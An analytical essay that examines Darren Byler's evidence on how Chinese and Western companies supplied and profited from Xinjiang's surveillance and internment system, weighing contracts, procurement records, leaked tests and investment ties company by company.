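# Darren Byler on the companies that supplied Xinjiang's surveillance technology

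## Who is Darren Byler, and why does he say companies helped build Xinjiang's surveillance system?

Darren Byler is an anthropologist who studies the surveillance and internment of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, in northwest China. His Simon Fraser University staff page lists him as an associate professor of international studies with a doctorate from the University of Washington. He speaks Uyghur and Mandarin. He began year-long periods of fieldwork in Ürümchi, the regional capital, in 2011 and 2014, and made a shorter trip in 2018. He says he has interviewed hundreds of Uyghurs, and he also uses procurement records and internal police files. His main books on the subject are *In the Camps* (2021), a short narrative book about the internment system; *Terror Capitalism* (2022), an academic monograph; and *Xinjiang Year Zero* (2022), which he edited with Ivan Franceschini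 and Nicholas Loubere.

The Chinese state hired private and state-owned firms to build much of Xinjiang's surveillance system, and Byler says the firms gained data and products they could use elsewhere. He calls this arrangement "terror capitalism".

Byler's argument rests on interviews, government documents and police files, each of which has limits. From early 2019 to May 2020 he spoke, in Kazakhstan and North America, with more than twelve former detainees and with dozens of detainees' relatives. The former detainees he met were people who got out, many of them because they already had residence or citizenship in another country. For ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020), he went through hundreds of government documents and found Safe City projects, the state's networked systems of cameras, databases and command centres, in dozens of Xinjiang counties.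 The article centres on a feasibility study, which shows what a county planned to buy but is weaker proof of what it installed. *Digital Turban-Head* (Byler, 2023) draws on police files from a mobile platform that Ürümchi police used from 2017 to 2019, and these come closest to showing daily practice.

Fieldwork is now close to impossible. ChinaFile's *Return of the Pekingologist* (2026) describes data-security laws that treat routine research inside China as potential espionage. The Xinjiang government has accused Byler of being a CIA agent; he told National Public Radio that he has never been affiliated with the US government.

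### Phones, faces and the camps

In *From Xinjiang to Mississippi*, Byler (2021) starts in the 1990s, when oil, gas and cotton drew Han Chinese companies and settlers into the Uyghur-majority south and employers largely shut Uyghurs out of the new jobs. In 2009 a Uyghur protest in Ürümchi ended in riots that killed more than 190 people, most of them Han. In late 2013 and early 2014 Uyghur attackers used knives, vehicles and explosives against civilians in Beijing, Kunming and Ürümchi. Regional leaders declared a "People's War on Terror" in May 2014.

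At first the authorities sent only religious leaders to re-education camps, extra-legal centres where detainees had to give up religious habits and learn Mandarin. In 2017 the authorities began to assess the entire Muslim adult population. ChinaFile's *In the Camps* (2021) gives the usual estimate of more than one million people incarcerated, and Byler has written of as many as 1.5 million. His firmest number comes from the neighbourhoods where he has the best police data. He reports in Allegra Lab's *Totalizing Infrastructures* that police there detained between 5 and 10 percent of ethnic minority adults. He has since spoken of more than a tenth of the population in "material confinement", which is above that range, though the phrase may also include people held in factories.

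Much of the evidence came from phones. Byler's 2020 article for the New Lines Institute, *The Global Implications of “Re-education” Technologies in Northwest China*, describes contractors, most of them low-paid and barely trained, who checked phones with tools that could recover deleted files. Former detainees told him of people interned for registering several SIM cards, installing WhatsApp or using a virtual private network (VPN) to get round Chinese censorship. The tools also searched for images of veiled women or bearded men and for Arabic script. In a 2023 interview with the anthropologist Xiao Ke, *Darren Byler on his book, Terror Capitalism*, he said that one such item could lead to interrogation and probably detention. He said that five, ten or twenty, depending on the category, would probably lead to a terrorism charge, because police took the number as a sign of intent to distribute.

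According to a government count Byler cites in his 2019 magazine essay *Ghost World*, 18.8 million of Xinjiang's 21.8 million residents had given biometric data in compulsory "health checks". By the end of 2017, Uyghurs and Kazakhs could enter a bank or shopping mall only after a camera matched their face to their ID card. One Kazakh woman told Byler she went through this more than ten times a day. Guards often waved Han residents through.

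The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police data system, pooled these records. Neighbourhood officers added interviews in which they rated each Muslim resident "safe", "average" or "unsafe", based on factors such as whether the person prayed regularly, had a passport or had a relative abroad. Police sent people rated "unsafe" to detention centres and pressed them to name others. A man Byler calls Alim was detained after returning from study overseas, then released after two weeks because a relative intervened. When he later scanned his ID at a mall, an alarm went off and officers took him away again. He was on an IJOP blacklist, and the officers advised him to "just stay at home".

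Byler passes on a warning from the political scientist James Leibold that the surveillance systems probably did far less than their makers advertised, and he notes that staff typed in much of the IJOP's data by hand. To American sceptics who suspect the surveillance was for show, he answers that automated detection of Islamic activity online led to the detention of hundreds of thousands of people. That is a good reply about the systems' consequences, but it doesn't show they were accurate, since a crude system can also lead to mass detention. His own cases suggest the tools were crude. Police took a student's use of a VPN to upload homework to an American university as a sign of terrorist guilt.

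### How terror capitalism works

The process starts when officials label Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims as potential terrorists, including people whose conduct, according to state documents, did "not reach the level of criminality". Byler rejects the milder term "counterterrorism capitalism" because it would take the category of terrorist as given, and he thinks the system itself creates that category and then invests in it.

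People given this label lose legal protection. Byler calls them "unprotected citizens", a term he also applies to undocumented migrants in the United States. His own American passport protected him when he was stopped at a checkpoint in Kashgar, in southern Xinjiang, in April 2018. A contractor took the passport and kept him waiting for nearly an hour, then an officer photographed him and sent him back to his hotel in a taxi. The young Uyghurs queuing beside him to hand over their phones had no such protection.

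The emergency also let local authorities hand policing work to companies through public-private partnerships, contracts under which a firm builds or runs a public system with state money. Byler points out that Chinese security companies depend on such work more than Western technology firms do. In 2016, infrastructure projects made up about $52 billion of China's security-technology market, compared with $32 billion for security products and $6.8 billion for alarms.

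Besides the fee, firms got face portraits, iris scans, voice recordings and phone histories from a population of some 15 million Muslims. Byler distinguishes his idea from "surveillance capitalism", Shoshana Zuboff's term for the business of harvesting consumers' online behaviour, because Google's users give at least tacit consent. By contrast, a village leader told the Kazakh woman quoted above that anyone who refused the scans would be sent to a camp.

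Byler also connects the surveillance system to factory labour. In late 2018 Xinjiang's development commission called the camps a "carrier" of economic stability, and manufacturers from eastern China moved in to use subsidised factories and assigned workers. Some workers came from the camps, while others were farmers who knew that the authorities treated refusing a job as a sign of extremism. Byler calls the checkpoints, cameras and phone tracking around them a "digital enclosure". In *The Digital Enclosure of Turkic Muslims*, published in Society and Space, he compares it with Marx's "original accumulation", in which landowners fenced off common land and left peasants with only their labour to sell.

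The companies at the end of this chain mostly make garments and textiles, and the ones in the middle sell cameras and software. Byler's claim that they belong to one economy depends on the checkpoints, because the surveillance systems supplied under contract keep factory workers from leaving. He supports this with interviews with former detainees. There is less evidence for the claim that the software firms profited from the data.

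### What the money figures count

Byler's best-known figure is $7.2 billion, which in 2021 he described as the state's estimated investment in Xinjiang's information-security industry in 2016 and 2017. Two years earlier, in *Ghost World*, he had given the same sum for "just the last two years", which would mean a later period. Only the 2021 version has a footnote. It cites a regional budget report for a rise of more than 90 percent in security spending, and an August 2017 trade-press article on how companies could get their share of the market. If the dollar estimate comes from the article, as seems likely, part of the 2017 money was still a projection.

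He also reports $65 billion in private contracts and $160 billion to government entities for infrastructure over the same two years. Both sums cover construction across the whole region, so neither measures what technology firms earned. He attributes most of the *increase* to detention facilities and related systems.

Byler also gives a figure of about $8 billion for the combined security and information technology market by 2018, with close to 1,400 private firms competing in it. Adding this market figure to the $7.2 billion would probably count some money twice, and Byler gives no source for it. The 1,400 figure needs even more care because its meaning varies. In *Ghost World*, it is the size of a security industry that employed everyone from Uyghur guards to software designers. In the New Lines article, the firms are first "competing" for contracts, and a few pages later "likely as many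 as 1,400 tech firms" are involved in the re-education system. A company that bid for contracts and won none would count as competing but not as involved.

### Does police data improve commercial products?

When an interviewer for the Los Angeles Review of Books asked Byler whether detainees served as guinea pigs for product development, he said yes, but added that the development pipeline is "an opaque process" and that researchers can only make inferences without internal company information. He looks at what else a firm sold alongside its police products and afterwards. Dahua, a camera maker, worked on "smart camp" systems in Xinjiang, sold "smart campus" systems to schools in eastern China, and supplied heat-sensing cameras to Amazon during the pandemic. The similarity between the camp and campus systems suggests a connection, but the same engineers could have built both from a common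 base without using any Xinjiang data. Measuring body temperature also doesn't obviously require images of Uyghur faces.

Economists have tested a general version of the claim. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and matched them to nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and to the official register of new software. They took each firm's first contract with a public-security agency. If the agency's prefecture had more surveillance cameras per head than the median, they classed the contract as data-rich, and otherwise as data-scarce. Both groups had won police work (387 firms in heavily watched prefectures, 532 in the rest), so the comparison removes much of what any police contract brings, such as cash and connections. In slightly simplified notation they estimated:

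yᵢₜ = Σₖ β₁ₖ Dₖᵢₜ Richᵢ + Σₖ β₂ₖ Dₖᵢₜ + αₜ + γᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the number of commercial programs firm i had released by half-year t. Dₖᵢₜ equals 1 when the firm is k half-years from its first contract, and Richᵢ equals 1 if that contract was data-rich. The terms αₜ and γᵢ account for differences between periods and between firms, and εᵢₜ is the error. The coefficient of interest, β₁ₖ, is the extra output that is associated with richer data.

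After three years, the commercial effect was about 1.9 additional products, or 20.2 percent of the pre-contract level. The firms also released 2.9 more government products. The two groups had been on similar paths before their contracts, and the result held when the economists dropped Beijing and Shanghai, counted only major releases, or excluded firms working in their home province. The commercial effect was about 1.0 after one year, fell to a statistically insignificant 0.5 six months later, and then rose.

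This is the best support for Byler's claim, and it comes from people who were not studying Xinjiang, which also limits it. The sample covers all of China, with no separate estimate for Xinjiang. Beraja and colleagues never observed a firm receiving or reusing police footage; they inferred access from the density of cameras. They counted programs, which is weak evidence of whether any algorithm became more accurate. Firms with data-scarce contracts also released more commercial software afterwards, about 5.8 products over three years. That larger rise does not isolate a cause, but it is consistent with the simpler possibility that police contracts helped companies grow with or without the data.

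### Capitalism or the Communist Party?

If the state declared the emergency, wrote the contracts and paid the bills, "capitalism" may be the wrong word for the result. Franceschini, in *Primo Levi, Camp Power, and Terror Capitalism*, an interview for the *Made in China Journal*, told Byler that some readers might accuse him of downplaying the agency of the Chinese authorities. (Franceschini is his co-editor, so this was a friendly challenge.)

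Byler conceded that the camps would probably not have been possible without Xi Jinping, the regional party secretary Chen Quanguo, the security official Zhu Hailun and the party-state behind them. He does not deny that the Party mandated and paid for the companies' part. But he objects that an account focused only on the leaders leaves out the economic conditions that produced the conflict and kept it going, from the resource boom of the 1990s to the later demand for cheap labour and new policing tools. He also thinks the term "state terror" too easily suggests a Cold War picture in which China is despotic and nothing comparable happens elsewhere.

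That leaves a narrower and more defensible claim than the name "terror capitalism" suggests. Some evidence shows that companies did more than take orders. Byler cites a March 2014 article from Xinhua, the state news agency, in which Alibaba's chief technology officer and the founder of the speech-recognition firm iFlytek discussed how their data could help counter Uyghur violence. The article appeared two months before the People's War on Terror began. Other evidence supports the critics. Chinese law obliges technology companies to open user data to the police, and the state froze funding for some Xinjiang projects in late 2017. Beraja, Kao and colleagues later found in *AI-tocracy* that local unrest in China leads to larger government purchases of facial recognition, so the demand has a political source. On this evidence, the companies appear to have been eager contractors, some of which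 pitched for the work early, but the Party still appears to have made the decision to intern people on a mass scale.

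## What does he say each company did, and how strong is the evidence?

Byler gives contract values for only two of the companies, the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. For the others he describes products, and for some of these companies he cites no sale in Xinjiang. Most of his claims come from a few paragraphs in his 2020 New Lines Institute article, so the strength of the evidence depends largely on that article's endnotes. The table lists these claims and the sources he cites for them. The Huawei entry comes from his ChinaFile article of the same year. All the firms except Dahua, Meiya Pico and FiberHome are "AI champions", companies that the Chinese state has named as national leaders in artificial intelligence.

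| Company | What Byler says it supplied | Contract value | What he cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | Safe City systems with "zero blank spaces" in Uyghur-majority areas | Nearly $300 million | Nothing |
| Dahua | Surveillance systems that supported re-education; "smart camp" technology | Over $900 million | Nothing for the money; Dahua's advertising for the camp technology |
| SenseTime | Face surveillance of over 2.5 million people, with SenseNets | None given | A journalist's book for use in Xinjiang; nothing for the 2.5 million |
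| Megvii | "Smart camp" tools and video analysis | None given | A 2017 industry survey |
| Yitu | Automated detection of Uyghur faces | None given | A newspaper investigation and Yitu's own publicity |
| Huawei | A "Uyghur alarm" tested with Megvii | None given | A trade publication's investigation |
| iFlytek, Meiya Pico, FiberHome | Transcription and translation of Uyghur speech | None given | News, trade and market reports |

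### Hikvision and Dahua

IPVM, an American trade publication on video surveillance, has documented Hikvision's contracts more fully than Byler has. Conor Healy's 2022 white paper for IPVM, *Hikvision, Xinjiang, Uyghurs & Human Rights Abuses*, lists five public-private partnerships from 2017, together worth RMB 1.86 billion. One covered the high-tech zone of Ürümchi ($73 million), and the others covered the counties of Yutian ($58 million), Lop ($55 million), Pishan ($53 million) and Moyu ($46 million). Those values add up to $285 million, though Healy gives the total as $275 million and IPVM had earlier put it at about $293 million. Exchange rates probably explain the differences. Hikvision listed the same five projects in its financial filings, so there is little doubt about the contracts themselves.

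In Moyu, Hikvision agreed to build and run a network of about 35,000 cameras, with face recognition at the entrances of all 967 mosques in the county. The tender also included six panoramic cameras for a re-education camp. In Pishan the company agreed to equip a "Transformation Through Education Center", an official term for a camp, and to operate the system until 2040. (Hikvision disclosed its withdrawal in December 2024, the same month as Dahua, according to Turkistan Times' *China’s Dahua Technology Ends Xinjiang Projects*.)

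The Moyu deal also shows how a poor county could afford such a system. According to Space War's *Chinese firms cash in on Xinjiang's growing police state*, an Agence France-Presse report, the county raised about 85 percent of the money from outside investment. It offered Hikvision an 8 percent annual return, which it hoped to pay from traffic fines generated by the new cameras. In the first ten months of 2017, Moyu spent over a billion yuan on public security, more than three times its total revenue. The financing arrangement supports Byler's idea of terror capitalism better than the headline contract values do, because it gave Hikvision a financial interest in the system beyond the sale of equipment.

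There is also evidence that the equipment was installed. Healy identifies Hikvision models in 2019 BBC footage of a camp and in a travel blogger's 2021 video of several detention sites. A former detainee, Ovalbek Turdakun, said that guards used Hikvision cameras with a speaker attached to stop him and his 22 cellmates from talking. Byler's interviewees described similar monitoring in their cells, where the lights never went off and a guard would shout through a speaker if they covered their eyes, but he doesn't say who made the cameras.

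Hikvision's part in the IJOP, the regional police data system, is less certain. Healy (2021), in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, told the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, that nobody knew of Hikvision working directly with its state-owned parent, China Electronics Technology Group, on the design. A year later he cited a Human Rights Watch report that Hikvision had won an IJOP construction contract, and a job advertisement in which an Ürümchi company said it was working with both firms. He also found a tender from the Aksu area in which officials wrote that most county and city command centres used Hikvision's platform. But they were justifying their decision to skip open bidding, so they had a reason to make Hikvision sound like the only option.

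IPVM also found advertisements for Hikvision workers to label images and video at a paramilitary police base in Ürümchi. The jobs were open only to Han applicants. Engineers use labelled footage to train recognition software, so this evidence is closer than most to the data pipeline Byler describes. Hikvision said that it had no research institute in Xinjiang and that the jobs served commercial customers. Healy concedes that the purpose of the labelling is unclear.

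Byler writes that Dahua "received" over $900 million in 2017, but it would be accurate to say that Dahua won contracts worth that much. His figure fits IPVM's *Evidence of Dahua's Involvement In Xinjiang Surveillance*, which lists five projects with contracts worth nearly $1 billion in total, money Dahua had not collected. More than two-thirds of that total, $686 million, was for one ten-year project in Yarkand county, or about $807 per resident. In 2018 Dahua reported that a national crackdown on government debt had stopped work there when the project was half built. Biometric Update's *Dahua distances itself from Xinjiang biometric surveillance by cancelling contracts* adds that some of the five projects had already ended before Dahua announced its exit.

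The evidence for the "smart camp" claim is even weaker. Byler's source is a Dahua page advertising such a system, and he says the term means "smart camp" or barracks, so the product could have been meant for soldiers. IPVM looked into this in 2018 and found no evidence that Dahua had directly supplied the re-education camps or the IJOP. Dahua's software for police is more incriminating. The company offered "real-time Uyghur warnings" in a December 2019 document and included a category for "Uyghurs with hidden terrorist inclinations" in another from March 2020.

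### SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and the speech firms

The New Lines article carries a correction about two rival computer vision companies. It now says that SenseTime, not Megvii, had openly admitted its software was in use in Xinjiang. The new information came from the journalist Kai Strittmatter, whose book *We Have Been Harmonized* (2019) Byler cites for a SenseTime spokesperson's remark that the software was "being used in Xinjiang" and had brought "some good feedback". The mistake was serious because Megvii has spent years denying involvement.

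The spokesperson's remark is good evidence that someone in Xinjiang used SenseTime's software, but it doesn't show who used it or for what. The evidence for the claim about 2.5 million people is weaker. Byler gives no source for the number, and he describes SenseNets as both a subsidiary and a joint-venture partner in the same sentence, so it's hard to tell how much control SenseTime had. Fortune's *In China, Facial Recognition Tech Is Watching You* (2018) reported that more than 40 municipal police forces had bought SenseTime systems. This shows that SenseTime had a large police business across China, but not that the business extended to Xinjiang. In a July 2019 patent filing, SenseTime gave the example of searching for a bearded, middle-aged Uyghur man in sunglasses, so its engineers had evidently thought about searching by ethnicity, whether or not the company sold the feature.

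Megvii's account has changed over time. In 2018 a vice-president denied that the company was involved in "controlling locals" but acknowledged sales to police across the country. Byler cites a December 2017 state-media article as evidence that those sales included Xinjiang. Megvii later argued that its code had ended up in Xinjiang police systems without its permission and had never been used. By December 2020 it was denying any business in Xinjiang beyond face-registration systems that connect hotels to the police. Byler thinks these answers contradict one another. The last two could both be true, since Megvii would not have sold code that ended up there without its permission. The state-media article is a more serious problem for Megvii if the police work it described went beyond hotels.

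Byler names a Yitu project called Dragonfly Eye, which drew on more than 1.5 billion faces, but he identifies no Yitu contract in Xinjiang. That number is larger than China's population, so the database was not specific to Xinjiang. The newspaper investigation he cites found police profiling Uyghurs in many parts of the country. Huawei says on its website that it has built Yitu's computer vision into its Safe City product, but the example it gives is catching pickpockets in Xiamen, across the country from Xinjiang.

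Byler says iFlytek, Meiya Pico and FiberHome developed tools that turned Uyghur speech into Chinese text, which police could search for criminal or "pre-criminal" content. Some of the evidence he cites shows only that iFlytek and Meiya Pico had large market shares. He also names Meiya Pico as a maker of the phone scanners that police contractors used. In an online interview, Baimurat, a former contractor who fled to Kazakhstan, described using one and said it also showed whether a person had travelled to Kazakhstan. His testimony is strong evidence that contractors used such scanners, but he doesn't name the manufacturer in the passages Byler quotes.

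### Shawan county

Byler's most detailed case is Shawan, a Han-majority farming county of about 200,000 people in northern Xinjiang, only 9,500 of them Uyghur. He worked from nearly 400 pages of material, comprising a 2017 feasibility study and two contracts. (Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg, who analysed the same project for ChinaFile, put the study at 200 pages, so his count may include the contracts.)

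Shawan had 484 cameras at the time, feeding several separate systems. The planners proposed 4,791 networked high-definition cameras. Seventy of these were for face recognition, and the planners meant to put 50 of the 70 in mosques. Police would also receive video from private cameras in hotels, schools, petrol stations and shops. The study named Megvii's Face++ as the recognition software.

At a checkpoint where people scan their ID cards, face recognition software compares each person's face with the portrait on record for their card (one-to-one matching). Without a card to identify the person, software for a street camera has to compare each passing face with every portrait on a list (one-to-many matching). It converts the face into a set of numbers, scores its similarity to each portrait, and raises an alarm if a score passes a chosen threshold. The Shawan system was supposed to check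 a face against 300,000 targeted people in 0.8 seconds, or 500,000 in one second. A list of 300,000 could include everyone in the county and 100,000 people from outside it.

Technicians would be able to "set the comparison threshold manually", and a lot depends on that setting. A lower threshold catches more of the people police want, but it also stops more people who merely look like them. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people with probability p. If the list has N people on it and the comparisons are independent, someone who isn't on the list sets off at least one false alarm with probability

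1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With a hypothetical error rate of one in a million and a list of 300,000, about 26 percent of innocent passers-by would trigger an alarm. Byler reports the planned speeds but no error rate, and without one, readers can't tell much from the speeds about how well the system would work.

The papers do prove that the county made purchases. On 11 December 2017 the Shawan police announced that Shenzhen Jiaxinjie Technology had won the contract. They would pay the company RMB 105 million to build the system and RMB 17.7 million a year for ten years to maintain it, so maintenance would cost more than construction. In other notices the police sought 82 iris scanners, 52 devices for taking portraits and 32 fingerprint machines. In one notice they said they would use the system to track "detainees and people undergoing education transformation", which links the purchases to the camps.

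Byler's evidence doesn't prove that Megvii's algorithm ever ran in Shawan. The planners specified Face++, but the contract went to another company, and Byler cites no record of that company buying a licence from Megvii. He is mostly careful about this. He describes a system that officials "hoped to purchase", and he kept the phrase "if the plan laid out in the feasibility study was implemented" when he reworked the article for *Xinjiang Year Zero*. He makes a stronger claim when he says that police put "significant portions" of the plan into operation, which he bases on procurement notices and dozens of state-media reports.

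Byler's own figures show that the county fell short of the plan in at least one respect. The study called for 77 small police stations, and local reports indicate that the county built 42 in 2017. In 2019 the Shawan police still spoke of needing to "debug" the system so that staff would no longer have to check people by hand.

### The "Uyghur alarm"

After Megvii's denial about the hotel, Byler describes a discovery from earlier the same month. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) describes a confidential test report, dated 8 January 2018, that reporters found on Huawei's public website. Huawei had supplied the servers, cameras and cloud platform, and Megvii had supplied the face-recognition software. The "basic functions" that Huawei verified included a "Uyghur alert", and Megvii's software had "passed".

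Huawei deleted the document after IPVM asked about it. The company said the report was "simply a test" that had not been used in the real world, and that it supplied only general-purpose products. A week later it added that it did not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group. Megvii said its products were "not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups" and would not discuss the document on the record.

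Megvii's answer is hard to reconcile with a test its software had passed. Healy points out that a company is unlikely to develop ethnicity detection by accident, because it is a separate product from face recognition and needs its own training set, with thousands of hand-sorted Uyghur faces. Huawei's claim that it doesn't develop such systems is also doubtful, because in July 2018 it and the Chinese Academy of Sciences applied to patent a system that classified passers-by as Han or Uyghur. Megvii filed a similar application in June 2019. But Huawei may be right about deployment, since the test report names no place where police used the alarm and IPVM didn't find one.

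The alarm is also weak evidence about Xinjiang. In Moyu, where about 97 percent of residents are Uyghur, an alarm for Uyghur faces would sound for nearly everyone. It would be far more useful to police in places with few Uyghurs. The tenders Healy quotes that explicitly include Uyghur detection come from Guangxi, Jiangsu and Gansu, and *Hikvision's Links to Human Rights Abuses in East Turkistan* (Setiwaldi, 2023) describes a December 2022 Hikvision contract with the same feature on the southern island of Hainan. So the test shows that the two firms were willing to build tools for ethnic profiling, but it doesn't refute Megvii's denial about its business in Xinjiang.

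### Hikvision's review of itself

Hikvision has done more than the other firms to answer the accusations. In January 2019 it hired Pierre-Richard Prosper, a lawyer and former US ambassador for war-crimes issues, to review its five Xinjiang projects. Hikvision has published one sentence of his findings. Prosper's team did not find that the company had entered the projects intending to engage in abuses, that it had "knowingly or intentionally committed human rights abuses itself", or that it had acted in "willful disregard".

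IPVM objected that neither Hikvision nor the law firm would release the report, and that the sentence is a denial of knowledge and intent, not a denial that abuses took place. It also pointed to the contracts, under which Hikvision was to operate the systems for 11 to 21 years. That undercuts the company's usual defence that it can't control its devices once installers have them. Fraser Sampson, then Britain's surveillance camera commissioner, rejected this defence in 2021 and called the projects "very clearly a joint enterprise arrangement". Hikvision accuses IPVM of bias, and the two have been quarrelling since at least 2017. But much of IPVM's case rests on tenders and Hikvision's own filings and product pages, which anyone can check.

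A leaked recording of Prosper speaking at a Hikvision conference in Sydney revealed more of the review in April 2023. According to The Intercept's *Leaked Tape Reveals How Spy Camera Firm Used Ex-U.S. Official*, he said his team had received about 15,000 pages and read about 5,000 of them line by line. He said they had found "concerning language" about Uyghurs and mosques, and that Moyu was the worst case on paper. He suggested that Chinese companies had heard about terrorism but not about the complaints of abuse, which he called "a blind spot". Gizmodo reported that he also said, "We're not going to absolve the company", because there were "some flags you should have looked at". Hikvision replied that it was aware of "room for further improvement".

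Prosper could have been honest in both the published sentence and the recording. He was asking whether Hikvision meant to take part in abuses, and he found no proof that it did. But his own remarks suggest that the company should have known about them, because a firm learns a good deal about a project when it bids to put cameras in a re-education camp and at the door of every mosque in a county.

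### What the systems could actually do

Byler accepts James Leibold's warning about the gap between advertised and actual capability, which applies to most of the product claims above. Hikvision, for example, advertised a camera that could tell Uyghurs from Han with at least 90 percent accuracy. If 10 of every 10,000 passers-by in an eastern city were Uyghur, and the camera were right about 90 percent of people in each group, it would flag 9 Uyghurs and 999 other people.

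Byler argues that people change their behaviour whether or not the technology works. He told Batke and Ohlberg that rumours "make people think it's better than it really is". His best example is Vera Zhou, a Hui student at the University of Washington whom police had detained and then confined to her home town of Kuytun. She came to believe that cameras could pick her out of a crowd. When she left her precinct, she would pretend to be a rich Han student, tell the guards she had forgotten her ID card and walk past. One day in 2019 she forgot to pretend and scanned her card at a mall, and an alarm went off. A check like that only needs to match a face to an ID card and find a police record. If the cameras had reliably recognised her without the card, her trick would probably have failed much earlier, but she mostly stopped going out anyway.

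Ordinary cameras could do a lot of harm when police made people monitor the footage. Baimurat said he and other contractors had to sit in front of monitors, and that their superiors punished them if they missed an alert. One day, while moving about 600 shackled detainees, he recognised one of them as a former contractor. A colleague later told him the man had been detained because a camera recorded him seeing a note on a prison floor that read "get me out of here", and he had not reported it.

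## How does he tie Western companies, universities and investors to these suppliers?

Byler titled the concluding chapter of *In the Camps* "Behind Seattle Stands Xinjiang". He modelled the title on "behind Manchester stands Mississippi", a phrase about the nineteenth-century cotton trade, in which English mills spun cotton that enslaved people had picked in the American South. The mill owners' business depended on plantations they didn't run. Byler thinks companies and researchers in the Seattle area, where Amazon and Microsoft are based, similarly share responsibility for what happened in Xinjiang.

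The cotton analogy fits only part of his evidence. Cotton travelled from Mississippi to Manchester, so the equivalent would be something developed in Xinjiang that people in Seattle now use. Byler's clearest example is a batch of cameras that Amazon bought from Dahua. Most of the other ties he describes run the opposite way, with American training, data and research partnerships helping Chinese companies. He acknowledges both directions, telling the Los Angeles Review of Books that Xinjiang stands "both behind and in front of Seattle" and reversing the phrase to "Behind & in Front of Xinjiang Stands Seattle" in *AI Concerns for Personal Freedoms and Government Misuse*, his July 2023 slides for New Mexico legislators. The Spectator headed *Pre-crime has arrived in China* (2022), Leith's favourable review of the book, with the stronger claim that the systems in the camps are "largely developed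 in Seattle". Byler says only that engineers there helped train some of the face-recognition software.

He makes the moral argument most fully in a column, The China Project's *Xinjiang* (2021). It starts from Hannah Arendt, who thought that mass internment depends on functionaries who don't think about what they are doing. Byler argues that in Xinjiang software does part of the evaluating, and that the clues behind an "untrustworthy" rating are often too numerous for a person to reason through. He concludes that moral judgement must extend to software designers "who may be many steps removed" from the result, but he doesn't set a limit on how far removed they can be.

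Terence Check, a US government lawyer writing in a personal capacity, challenges Byler on this in *BOOK REVIEW*, published in The Cipher Brief. He accepts that some companies were directly involved in the camps, but thinks that blaming Silicon Valley as a whole is like blaming Detroit carmakers because the Chinese authorities move detainees in trucks and vans.

A carmaker seems blameless in that example because it sells a general-purpose product and doesn't know who will end up in the back. So the objection fails wherever a Western company pitched its product for this kind of policing, or carried on after it had good reason to know. From October 2019 it was hard not to know. That month the US Commerce Department put eight Chinese technology companies, including Dahua, Megvii and SenseTime, on its Entity List because of abuses in Xinjiang. (Americans need a licence to export US goods, software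 or technology to anyone on the list.)

### Training and open data

Byler ties Microsoft to these suppliers mainly through Microsoft Research Asia, the company's research lab in Beijing. He told the Los Angeles Review of Books that co-founders of the lab became key investors and executives at Megvii in the mid-2010s, and that Microsoft alumni also founded SenseTime and Yitu. Megvii also had a research office near Microsoft's main campus that employed University of Washington graduates.

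Microsoft was one source of expertise among several. Hawkins (2020), in *Banned, But Not Broken*, traces SenseTime to a lab that co-founder Tang Xiao'ou, who had a doctorate from MIT, set up at a university in Hong Kong in 2001. Check's objection works well here. A lab that trains researchers has little control over where they work years later, and Byler offers no evidence that Microsoft helped with these companies' police contracts or knew about them in advance.

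University of Washington researchers released MegaFace, a collection of a million photographs of more than 690,000 people, so that anyone could test face recognition software. Earlier tests had used only 13,000 images, according to the university's paper *How well do facial recognition algorithms cope with a million strangers* (2016). The software had to pick out the right person from among these strangers, the same one-to-many matching that Shawan's planners wanted.

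Harvey (2021), in *MegaFace*, describes a larger version of the dataset with about 4.75 million faces, all taken from photographs on Flickr. The photographers had barred commercial use of 69 percent of the pictures. Megvii downloaded the dataset, and Harvey found download requests from SenseTime, SenseNets, Hikvision and Huawei, as well as from Google, Europol and the head of the American face-recognition company Clearview AI. More than 300 research groups were working with MegaFace in 2016, before the mass detentions began.

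These records show that Xinjiang's suppliers wanted the data and that at least one of them got it. They don't show that MegaFace improved the software police used in Xinjiang, since a company can use a benchmark just to measure a finished product. SenseTime soon had far more faces of its own. Hawkins reports that Tang said in a presentation that the number of faces under study had grown from 300,000 in 2015 to 200 million by 2017, about 42 times the size of the larger MegaFace set. Still, the university had more information about its users than a carmaker would, because people had to ask for the data, and it could have noticed that surveillance companies and police forces were among them.

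### Research and investment after the Entity List

In his 2020 New Lines Institute article, Byler argues that American institutions kept working with the listed companies. He says that the US Army and Navy funded joint research with some of them as recently as 2019, and that MIT was still accepting their money. He also says that the research director of Megvii's American arm had published with people who were by then at Stanford, Duke and four other universities, and with researchers at Facebook, Google and Adobe. He gives no endnotes for these claims.

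Hawkins's reporting supports part of the claim about MIT. In 2018 SenseTime joined the university's "Quest for Intelligence", a large artificial intelligence programme, and its money supported 27 projects involving about 50 faculty members. MIT disclosed to the government $8.5 million in donations that year from the foundation through which SenseTime gave. A further gift in 2019 was worth between $1 million and $4 million, according to a person familiar with it. After the Commerce Department listed SenseTime, MIT said it would review the relationship, but later said it would not return the donations. It also said that its staff had chosen the projects, the results would be open, and SenseTime would own none of the intellectual property. It is fair to criticise MIT for keeping the money after the listing, but Hawkins doesn't report any later gift, so Byler's "continue to accept" goes a little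 further than her evidence.

The joint papers are harder to judge because Byler gives no dates for the Megvii director's papers, and the co-authors' current jobs don't show where they worked when the papers were written. Some of the papers may date from earlier in the director's career. Byler says that some partnerships may have ended, but that "a cursory investigation" found many still going. Without a list of papers, readers can't tell how many began or continued after October 2019.

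Reporters, not Byler, uncovered the investment ties. In a BuzzFeed News investigation published on 30 May 2019, *US Universities And Retirees Are Funding The Technology Behind China's Surveillance State*, Mac (2019) identified six universities and at least 19 public pension plans or retirement systems with indirect stakes in SenseTime or Megvii. They had invested as "limited partners", committing money to private funds whose managers chose the companies. Princeton, Duke and MIT, for example, had invested in Qiming Venture Partners, which joined a $100 million funding round for Megvii in late 2016. Fourteen public pension funds had stakes in SenseTime through the private equity firm Silver Lake. One of them was the Washington State Investment Board, so schoolteachers in Seattle had a small financial interest in the company, probably without knowing it.

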